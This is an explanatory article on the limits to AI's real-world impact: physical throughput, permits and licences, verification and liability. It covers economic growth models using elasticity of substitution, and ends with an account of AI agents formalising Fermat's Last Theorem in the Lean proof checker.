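# Limits on what AI systems can do in the world: throughput, trusted interfaces, verification and liability

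## What limits an AI system's effect on the world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can draft a plan for a factory in a few minutes, but building the factory takes a year or more, and getting the permit can take as long again. If the factory is to make a new medicine, the trials take years. Many forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, science and war predict large changes soon because thinking has become fast and cheap. Another view is that once thinking is cheap, other things limit the pace of change, and four matter most: physical throughput, the channels through which other people accept an action, the capacity to check what is true, and the need for a legal party who is liable for the result.

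### The four limits

Throughput is how much physical work a process can complete in a given time. It depends on machines, materials, workers and waiting times. A bakery whose only oven bakes forty loaves an hour can sell at most forty an hour, even with a better recipe.

A trusted interface is an account, licence, permit or other channel through which people and institutions accept an action as valid. Even a perfect driver cannot rent a car without a licence. More skill would not change that, so this limit can remain however capable AI systems become.

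Verification means establishing, by measurement, test or audit, that a claim about the world is true or that an action had the intended result. A homeowner who suspects a leak behind the bathroom wall can reason about it, but eventually someone has to open the wall. Only so much checking can be done in a given time. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on AI and the demand for labour, gives a way to calculate the share of output that gets checked. Suppose software can do a fifth of the checking in some occupation, and the available people can do half of the rest. The checked share of the output is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the AI's output doubles while the staff stays the same, people can do only a quarter of their part, so the checked share drops to 0.4 and the amount of unchecked work triples.

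The last limit is the need for a liability-bearing entity, meaning a person, company or public body that others can sue, fine, insure or strip of a licence for what an AI system does. For example, a landlord who has a flat rewired wants a certificate naming the electrician, because the insurer will want someone to pursue if the flat burns down.

A certificate for electrical work shows how these limits overlap, since it records a test, depends on a licence and names a responsible party. The limits can be distinguished by asking what would remove each one. A better testing instrument would make verification easier. A law that let a software company register as an electrical contractor would give it access to a trusted interface. Liability would still be a limit, because neither change would provide the money to pay for a building that burned down.

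When AI systems produce more work than people can check, someone can also be liable for work that nobody has verified. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) considers organisations that use AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with tools and limited human direction. Running more agents raises the number of decisions per hour that need approval almost without bound, while the number that reviewers can meaningfully check grows at best in proportion to the staff. The paper concludes that once decisions arrive faster than reviewers can check them, no individual can really be responsible for what is approved. A reviewer who approves a change to a program because the automated tests passed, without understanding the change, has not verified it in the paper's sense. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements behind it, and a court might still hold the reviewer liable.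 But the reviewer's approval would no longer be evidence that anyone had understood the change.

### When a limit binds

Almost any undertaking faces all four limits, but most of them do not matter most of the time. A limit binds when it sets the pace at a given moment, so that easing any other changes little. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it is out of planes. Easing a binding limit therefore helps only until another limit binds. With ten planes and six pilots, for example, an air force can fly six planes. Four more pilots raise that number to ten, but a fifth adds nothing because planes are now the binding limit.

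People often misjudge which limit is holding progress back, and they tend to pick the one that the new technology addresses. Hyperdimensional's *A Cascade of Conscientiousness*, which announced a robotics policy project at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives an example from open-pit mining. Mines can already run their ore trucks without drivers, but this does not transform the economics of the mine, because a driver's wage is small compared with the cost of maintaining the engine and tyres and of the fuel needed to haul a loaded 400-ton truck out of the pit. In house building, elder care and the skilled trades, the scarce resource is a capable person on site to judge, handle things and bear responsibility, so automation could change a great deal. The announcement also names laws and regulations as the main impediment to building and spreading such machines. That may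 be right, but the project aims to change those laws, so its announcement could be expected to emphasize them.

### Delay, cap and redirection

A limit that binds may delay an AI system's effect, cap it or redirect it. A delay can leave the eventual effect unchanged, as when a factory waits two years for a building permit and then produces as much as its owners planned. A cap holds the effect below some level for as long as the limit stands. Amodei's example is chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another, which he expects even a very powerful AI to predict only marginally further ahead than today's computers do. A redirected effect arrives in another place, by another method or through other people.

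Redirection is easy to overlook if one watches only the blocked channel. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI tools that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, contrasts this with a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The hospitals' purchasing processes did not stop doctors from using a chatbot on their own, though the figure does not measure how many treatments changed as a result. Redirection across borders works in a similar way. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder expects that if one US state regulates robots away, the factories will be built in a neighbouring state. Binder uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

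According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result rises with the scarcity of experts and the time errors take to appear. Firms under that pressure deploy systems unchecked, and hidden risks build up. If this is right, a lack of verification slows AI down only where somebody, such as a regulator, an insurer or a cautious customer, refuses to act without it.

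Whether an obstacle counts as a delay or a cap also depends on how far ahead one is planning. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) cites the London Underground, which still employs well-paid train drivers although the technology to partly or wholly replace them has existed for decades. The drivers may eventually be replaced, but a forty-year delay is in effect a cap for anyone planning ten years ahead.

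### A ten-year project

If a ten-year project involves two years of thinking (research, design, planning) and eight years of building and waiting, it would still take eight years even if AI reduced the thinking time to zero. The project would therefore run at most 1.25 times as fast (10 ÷ 8).

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. Karthik Duraisamy applies it to science and engineering in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025). If a share f of the work becomes S times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/S) times as fast. As S grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − f), which is 1.25 when f = 0.2.

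| Change to the project | Thinking (years) | Building and waiting (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 0.2 | 8 | 8.2 | 1.22 |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Building and waiting halved, thinking unchanged | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| Thinking takes no time, building and waiting halved | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

Making thinking ten times as fast provides nearly all of the gain from faster thinking. Any further speedup, even to infinite speed, saves at most another fifth of a year, which is less than halving the slow part would save.

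The speed-up depends heavily on the share of what holds a field back that AI could address. Duraisamy offers estimates of this share as guesses. For commercial aviation he puts it at about 30 per cent, which gives a speed-up of about 1.4. The rest is prototypes, physical tests, regulators and the replacement of whole fleets. For pure mathematics he puts it at 90 per cent, which gives a speed-up of 10. Small errors matter a lot at the high end, where a guess of 95 per cent instead of 90 would have doubled the speed-up to 20.

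The calculation depends on the eight years staying fixed. Opponents reasonably dispute this, even for AI that isn't superhuman. With better thinking, engineers can replace a prototype with a simulation or pick a design that fails fewer tests, which shortens the eight years. Duraisamy concedes that the shares could shift once AI passes some threshold of ability. The calculation also covers only one project. When thinking takes less time and labor, a company can start many more projects at once, at least until they all have to wait for the same machines and inspectors.

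### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the best-known versions of this argument in an October 2024 essay that is otherwise very optimistic about the speed of progress, especially in biology. He proposed asking how much a given task benefits from more intelligence, and listed five factors that limit the benefit: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. The speed of the outside world corresponds roughly to throughput. The need for data belongs mostly with verification; physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Constraints from humans cover laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, so they include both trusted interfaces and liability. Complexity and physical laws limit what anyone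 can do, with or without AI. Amodei expected the five factors to limit AI heavily at first, but less over time as AI systems found ways around them, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people and organisations to adopt those products are separate stages, each with its own speed limits. Part of their evidence is that safety failures make institutions careful. For example, a sepsis predictor from Epic, a maker of hospital software, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. They also point to how lightly people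 used the technology. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Those figures are old, as they come from an August 2024 survey. The AI Futures Project also objects to measuring use by hours, because even a brief session could have a large effect, for example if an official took a tariff rate from a chatbot.

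In a later guide to the essay, on their newsletter, also named AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more sharply that many of the limits on AI lie outside AI systems, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they say a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their thesis. This is consistent, but it means that only measured effects in the world can count against the thesis, not benchmark results or proofs.

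In their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) move from predicting that AI's effects will be slow to asking how to speed them up. They sort opinion by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks, or binding limits, between that power and its effects. They argue that many AI executives accept the power and ignore the bottlenecks, and they link to Amodei's essay as an example, although that essay lists five. Defenders of existing institutions see the bottlenecks clearly but treat them as permanent. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously. For example, they agree with the objection that clinical trials, not drug discovery, hold medicine back, and then ask how to make the trials faster.

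Opponents answer that a capable enough AI would work to remove these limits. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Binder thinks machines could eventually build more machines without human labour, and treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years at worst.

### Eight cases

Both sides can therefore accept the arithmetic of the ten-year project and still disagree about whether the eight years will shrink, how fast, and who will shrink them. Evidence on these questions has to come from particular sectors, and eight cases cover a useful range. The first is the checking of discoveries, both in mathematics, where almost all of the work is thought, and in the laboratory, where researchers must also wait for experiments to run. New medicines and robot manufacturing also depend heavily on physical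 processes. Data centres show the obstacles other than money, because their builders have plenty of it. Robotaxis, shops run by AI agents, and medical prescriptions all require someone else's permission before a capable system may act. The last case is the choice of military targets in the 2026 Iran war, because an army at war needs far fewer outside permissions.

These sectors are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each limit is across the economy. But the same three questions apply to each sector: which limit binds, what rate people actually measure (patients enrolled, megawatts connected, rides completed), and what has eased the limit so far. The last question bears most directly on the dispute. Cases where AI itself shortened the wait support the opponents. If a legislature or a new production line shortened it, the limit could evidently be eased, but by something other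 than intelligence.

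## Economic models of cheap intelligence and scarce complements

In the ten-year project, no amount of thinking could replace building. A whole economy can substitute one input for another more easily. For example, a delivery company with plenty of analysis but few lorries can plan better routes and carry more with the same lorries, up to a point. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a production function, an equation that gives total output for any quantities of the inputs. Many models of AI and growth use one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES).

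### The production function

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If an input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the others, firms use about σ per cent more of it relative to them. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits output however plentiful the other is. Above 1, they are substitutes, and output can grow without limit even if only one input increases. In a constant-elasticity model, σ stays the same whatever the quantities of the inputs.

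Let X be the output of the tasks that AI makes cheap, Z the output of all other tasks, and a the weight of the AI tasks, a number between 0 and 1. Total output Y is then

Y = [a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term with X shrinks to zero as X becomes free and unlimited. If Z stays the same, output therefore approaches a finite limit of (1−a)^(σ/(σ−1)) × Z.

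Nobody can observe the weight a directly, but statisticians do measure how much income each group of tasks earns. In a competitive market an input earns what its last unit adds to output, and this makes the income share of the other tasks equal to (1−a)·(Z/Y)^((σ−1)/σ). If the AI tasks earned a share s before the change, that expression equals 1−s. Substituting it into the result and dividing by the old output gives the factor by which total output rises:

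(1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the same formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* For tasks that earn half of all income, output doubles when σ = 0.5 (an exponent of −1) and rises sixteenfold when σ = 0.8 (an exponent of −4).

The table applies the formula to three shares of income. One is about 2 per cent, which is software's share of US output. Another is one third, which Jones and Tonetti use to represent all cognitive work. They reason that two thirds of income goes to labour and about half of that might be work at a computer.

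| σ | Software free (s = 0.02) | Cognitive work free (s = 1/3) | Half of all tasks free (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.03 | 1.84 | 2.83 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 5.06 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | 512 |

At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes 1/(1−s), which is Amdahl's law with shares of income in place of shares of time. At lower values of σ, an economy gains less than the ten-year project would. For software alone, the choice of σ hardly matters. For half of all tasks, a low σ gives a gain of 19 per cent, which the US economy achieves in about a decade anyway, while a high σ makes people hundreds of times richer.

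The formula also leaves out any reassignment of the people who used to do the tasks that have become free. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the output of those tasks would double when s = 0.5, and the gain at σ = 0.5 would be fourfold instead of twofold. Some of them surely would move, so the formula understates the gain, but the gain would be finite even if they all did.

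### How large σ is

Most of the evidence on σ concerns capital and labour rather than AI and everything else. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 between tasks. They cite a meta-analysis of capital and labour with a mean estimate of 0.3, and more recent work with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper bounds because the estimates also reflect firms' ability to shift tasks from workers to machines, while σ measures how well one task substitutes for another.

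They also look at what the economy pays for computers. When an input becomes abundant and σ is below 1, its price falls faster than its quantity rises, so its share of income drops. Computers earned about 4.3 per cent of US business income at the height of the dot-com boom and earn about 3.0 per cent now, even though a chip holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is decent evidence that computing and other inputs have been complements since 2000. It is less clear whether the same applies to software that can do a whole job, since earlier computers always needed somebody to operate them.

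Other modellers choose higher values. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), calibrated models of AI-driven growth use values of σ between 0.5 and 0.67. The paper uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. If half of all tasks became free, the gain would range from nothing at σ = 0 to nearly thirtyfold at σ = 0.83.

Jones, meanwhile, has lowered his value for σ. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), by the blogger Bayesian Investor, reports that a later version of Jones's paper with Tonetti uses 0.2. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay on the subject, gives a gain of 19 per cent if AI replaces half of all inputs, which is what the formula yields at σ = 0.2. Two people who agree completely on what AI will be able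 to do can therefore expect either a 19 per cent gain or a sixteenfold increase, depending on whether they choose 0.2 or 0.8.

### Why more intelligence may stop helping

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. Tasks that a person could do remotely belong to the intelligence sector. Surgery and classroom teaching take a great deal of thought, but they belong to the physical sector because someone has to be there. Each sector has its own capital (AI in the first, machines and buildings in the second), workers move freely between sectors, and a CES function combines the two outputs.

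In this model, intelligence reduces waste in the work that physical equipment and bodies do. A school with perfect teaching materials still needs teachers in classrooms. Once the waste is gone, more intelligence has nothing left to improve, which Kording and Marinescu call saturation. This follows from the formula because, when σ is below 1 and physical output is fixed, each further unit of intelligence adds less, and eventually almost nothing.

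Kording and Marinescu's evidence that saturation happens in practice is suggestive at best. Information technology added no more than about one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, far less than one might have expected from the rise in computing power. US adults interviewed in August and November 2024 reported time savings from generative AI that came to 1.4 per cent across the whole population. Both findings fit saturation, but slow adoption or chatbots that were not yet very good would produce the same pattern. Kording and Marinescu also note that the highest earners do not have the highest measured cognitive ability, but this is weak evidence because differences between people are tiny compared with the growth in AI that the model describes.

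No one has directly measured how well intelligence substitutes for physical work, as Kording and Marinescu acknowledge. They instead use an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, the middle of the range for capital and labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The analogy is loose, because much of what factory workers do is lifting, fitting and fastening, which the model would count as physical.

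The main simulation holds all capital fixed and gradually shifts intelligence tasks to AI. Wages rise at first because plentiful intelligence makes every physical worker more productive. They then fall as people who lose intelligence work move into physical jobs, where more workers must share the same tools and buildings. Doubling the physical capital raises peak wages and makes the early rise steeper.

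Kording and Marinescu state in their list of parameters that they chose two of the model's weights to illustrate the rise and fall in wages, so that shape should not be read as a forecast. With a larger weight on the physical sector (0.35 instead of 0.20), wages rise all the way to full automation. They also rise if the stock of AI keeps growing. In a run where AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years and the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages climb quickly and then level off. When the stock doubles every two years, wages climb more slowly but still do not fall.

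If the elasticity of substitution between the sectors (σ) is 1.33 instead of 0.6, and AI doubles every two years, wages fall before full automation and grow without limit afterwards. Easier substitution raises output and, in the very long run, wages, but it hurts workers during the transition because customers can do without them. A video consultation that replaces a clinic visit is a small example of this substitution. If many physical services are replaced in similar ways, the effective σ will rise over time and the saturation point will move further out.

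The ceiling on output and the levelling-off of wages both depend on physical output staying fixed. Kording and Marinescu defend this assumption by comparing how fast prices have fallen. The price of AI for a given task has been halving about every six months, while the average industrial robot took from 1995 to 2025 to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000. The comparison is a fair description of the past thirty years, but the assumption would fail if AI and robots began to build factories and more robots at the pace of Binder's input-output estimate, because the physical sector would then grow too.

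### Automation since 1950 and after

Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a long list of essential tasks rather than as two sectors. Either people or machines can do each task, and because they are perfect substitutes within it, a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is only 0.3, so the tasks in shortest supply are weak links that hold down total output, however well machines do the rest.

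They use this model to ask how much of past US growth came from automation. At the moment a firm replaces a worker with a machine, it gains nothing, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, since machines keep improving and people hardly do. In the model, growth in total factor productivity (output growth that more capital and labour cannot explain) therefore has two parts:

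productivity growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

For US private business from 1950 to 2023, general improvement was about −0.1 per cent a year, capital's share was 0.35, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. These figures imply productivity growth of −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 per cent a year, which matches the official figure. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no further task had passed to machines after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already had, the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth. Weak links limit the gains from better machines on a fixed set of tasks, so growth depends on extending machines to more tasks.

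The income shares and productivity growth come from official statistics, but no statistical office records what share of tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share in private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. If automation went only half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between the improvement rates of machines and people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines improved much faster. The share of growth lost also depends on σ, rising from 57 per cent at σ = 0.1 to more than 100 per cent at σ = 0.5.

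To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti also model research as a set of tasks. Automation then produces more ideas, which improve machines, which take over more tasks. They run the model with two speeds of improvement. In the run where AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above the old trend. In the other run, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. No real economy can do that, and the model leaves out limits such as land and ores, but the date is a rough guide to how long the weak links delay explosive growth. The fast run also starts from growth of 4.2 per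 cent, about twice the actual US rate.

In each run, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do all of them, people always keep a few per cent, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If people keep some essential tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve. They chose 0.5 per cent a year for that rate by introspection, guided by their low historical estimates. In the slow run, the three assumptions give nearly identical results for 75 years, so nobody living through that period could tell from growth figures whether people would keep some tasks forever.

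Whether growth explodes in the model depends on how strongly it feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number Φ, which must exceed 1 for an explosion. Approximately,

Φ = [improvement of people + automation rate/(1−σ)] / growth rate of output

where the automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With the figures for private business this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. With the computer industry's automation rate of 4 per cent it is about 2. But putting σ = 0.6, Kording and Marinescu's value, into the private-business figures gives about 1.6. An economy that automates no faster than it did in the past would then be heading for an explosion too, if a slow one. The mildness of the slow run thus rests on a σ that nobody has measured for the tasks in question.

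Jones and Tonetti's estimates have also changed between versions. Their projection for output in 2060 fell from 19 per cent above trend in the January 2026 version to 13 per cent in the March version. Slides that Jones presented in May show growth reaching 13 per cent in the fast run, up from nearly 10 per cent in March. In every version growth speeds up slowly at first, so that result is more reliable than the exact figures.

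### Would a better model remove the weak links?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the January version contains nothing specific to AI and that a growth economist ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. The March version keeps the features he criticises.

The model assumes that new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey argues that, in reality, inventors can earn the most by working on a bottleneck task, so research would aim at it. This is plausible, and it would raise the automation rate. But if nursing is the scarce task, research on robot nurses only brings forward the day when nursing is no longer scarce, and the limit remains until then. Such research turns a permanent limit into a delay only if it automates tasks that would otherwise always have needed humans.

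Coey also proposes adding digital workers, AI systems that do a task alongside or instead of people and whose number grows with investment. This would relieve the main drag on growth in the model, the slow growth of human labour. In his equation, though, digital labour enters a task just as a machine does. If digital workers can do only cognitive tasks, output rises by the 19 per cent shown in the table above for free cognitive work at σ = 0.3, plus whatever the displaced people add elsewhere. If they can also control robots that do the physical tasks, human labour is no longer a weak link, and growth explodes as in the full-automation case that Jones and Tonetti already include.

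A stronger objection is that the model may overstate how hard new ideas will be to find. It relies on past data, in which each round of discoveries has made the next one harder, but Coey suggests that AI makes it easier to find and recombine earlier work. Raising the relevant parameter from the calibrated −2 to −1 would lift Φ in the slow run from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would explode instead of settling down. The explosion would probably take a long time, since even a Φ of about 2 took four decades. Self-improving AI, which Coey also finds missing from the model, would similarly speed up the discovery of ideas without making any task less essential.

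His last objection is to the assumption that machines cannot help people do a human task better. A nurse with a good diagnostic assistant may care for more patients, even if no machine can replace the nurse. This would matter most if some tasks stay human forever, because long-run growth would then equal the rate at which people improve. If tools raised that rate from 0.5 to 3 per cent a year, the economy would keep growing faster than it does today, even with its weak links.

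Coey built no model and acknowledges that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them, but others have built some. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn from data and eventually take over every task, even though the tasks are complements, as long as σ is not too high. This result holds in the limit and gives no date for full automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Neither result contradicts Jones and Tonetti, because growth in their model explodes once machines do everything.

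Bayesian Investor concludes that the debate should be about when general-purpose robots will arrive rather than about σ, which stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blog predicts that the robots will arrive around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 per cent by 2040. It is right that robots are important, and it locates the disagreement better than most of the economists do. But it also expects energy to be a weak link after 2030, and σ would still matter then, because it describes how badly any scarce input holds down output, whether or not a person supplies it.

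So the objections mostly speed the result up. It fails if machines can do every essential task, and in these models a firm uses such machines whenever they are cheaper, without needing a permit or anyone to accept liability. A law that requires a licensed human for some step creates a task that machines cannot take over, however good they are. The last few per cent in Jones and Tonetti's simulation could consist largely of such tasks, though a legislature could quickly remove the requirements.

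### Harm through the weak links

The complementarity that slows AI's benefits may also speed up the damage it does. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link of a chain can do great harm, even though strengthening one link achieves little. His example is an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering, which a malicious person could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

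In the production function, losing most of an input can reduce output far more than an unlimited supply would raise it. If software accounts for 2 per cent of income and σ = 0.5, unlimited free software raises output by 2 per cent, but losing 99 per cent of software cuts output by about two thirds, to 1/(0.02 × 100 + 0.98), or 0.34 of its previous level. The calculation leaves no time for repairs or for going back to paper, so a real attack would do less damage. The asymmetry is still clear, and it holds for any essential input that accounts for a small part of costs, such as electricity or payments.

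Jones does not model the attackers. They also face limits, especially if they need to grow and spread a virus rather than send commands over a network, and defenders can use AI to find the same weaknesses. But software attacks depend little on physical throughput and need no permit, so slow growth in output is no reason to expect misuse to be slow too.

### When checking is the scarce input

None of these growth models includes the possibility that a machine's output is wrong. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu make verification the scarce complement to cheap work by AI agents. Every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The measurability gap is the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check. The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples in the table are illustrative.

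| Zone | Automating it | Verifying it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Copying invoices whose totals must add up |
| Runaway risk | Cheap | Unaffordable | A maintenance plan whose mistakes show after twenty years |
| Human artisan | Hard | Affordable | Mending a burst pipe |
| Pure tacit | Hard | Unaffordable | Winning the trust of a wary negotiating partner |

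This helps explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first. A user can tell within seconds whether a picture is good. As agents take on longer projects, more of their work falls into the runaway risk zone. When a firm uses that work unchecked, other people bear part of the risk, and measured output can keep rising while its real value does not. In this theory, verification limits how much useful work AI produces, but not how much it produces in total.

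The paper assumes that the cost of automating falls exponentially while the cost of checking does not. If so, the gap between the two costs widens, a shrinking share of AI output is checked, and pay moves towards people who can check results or take responsibility for them. Some firms may sell insurance together with the output. The assumption is not based on data about actual checking costs, and the gap would not widen if AI made checking cheaper as fast as it made production cheaper.

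Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the supply of people who can check AI systems' work to shrink as well. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, and firms that automate this work stop training the experts they will need later. Senior staff record what they know as training data for the systems that replace them. As a partial remedy, they suggest that people could practise on AI simulations and become experts sooner.

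*Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using one AI system to check another can produce false confidence, because systems with similar training tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 reports, of which 100 contain a serious error. A checker that makes different mistakes and catches 90 of the errors leaves 10 among the 910 approved reports, or about 1 per cent. A checker with similar training to the agent might catch only 30, leaving 70 among 970, or about 7 per cent. A manager who sees only that the reports passed a second system cannot tell which error rate applies, and running the same checker again will not help.

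This problem is less serious where work can be checked without relying on the judgement of a similar model, for example by a laboratory measurement or by a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. Where such checks are cheap, the cost to verify can fall along with the cost to automate, and the assumption behind the widening gap does not hold.

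## Checking discoveries in mathematics and in the laboratory

Until recently, mathematicians could check a long proof only by reading it, which was slow and easy to get wrong. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles needed another year and help from Richard Taylor to close it. In August 2026, AI agents took 11 days to rewrite the proof in a form that a computer can check. In chemistry and biology, a computer can do only part of the checking, because researchers have to make something, measure it and decide what the measurement means.

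### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, someone has to name a whole number and show that twice that number equals the sum, because a number is even if it is twice some whole number. If the two even numbers are 2m and 2n, that whole number is m + n, because 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A textbook would leave this to the reader. In Lean the author writes out every step, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms, a definition or an earlier theorem.

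The kernel applies the same checks whoever wrote the proof, so an AI system can guess, misstate theorems and fail many times, as long as the final version passes. The kernel also contains nothing learned from data, so it does not tend to miss the same errors as the AI system whose work it checks.

The check is quick even for proofs that nobody could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean reported that the code had passed the check and said it had full confidence in the proof.

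Lean is still software, and it has bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a fake proof a few lines long that Lean marked as correct. The proof used a command for cutting a piece out of a text, which gave two different answers when the cut was extremely far along. The piece was empty by Lean's mathematical definition, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Together, these answers implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and one can prove anything from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, because the fake proof used an option that trusts the results of compiled programs. This option appeared as an extra axiom when Trail of Bits asked Lean to list what the theorem depended on, so anyone who looked at the list would have been warned. Lean's developers finished fixing the bug five days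 after the report.

A bug in the kernel would be more serious. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about number sequences. The best protection is to run a proof through several kernels written in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug.

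### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Stacks Project

Formalising a proof, which means translating it from ordinary mathematical writing into code, took much more work than running the check. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks, even when the computer already has all the concepts. At a week per page, the 129 pages that Wiles published on Fermat's Last Theorem would take one person two and a half years. They also rely on decades of other people's results, most of which nobody had formalised. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to formalise all of this, and according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he had a five-year grant for it.

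Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the same task to Claude. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together. The agents succeeded once they used Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, helped build. The platform keeps a tree of statements linked by proofs. An agent can see which statements the final theorem still needs, pick one and work on it while other agents prove the statements it depends on.

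Dozens of agents finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 17 August. Anthropic reports that the proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, and that it uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and only Lean's three standard axioms. People wrote one line, the statement of the theorem, and sometimes told the agents what to do next. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, shows that on the fifth morning the agents planned one to three weeks for the rest of one major step, which they finished that evening. The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. A false statement could not have ended up in the finished proof, but trying to prove it could have wasted days of work.

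The run produced about six billion tokens (word fragments), so it was not cheap. But in three days, using three personal subscriptions, Anthropic's researchers also formalised Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

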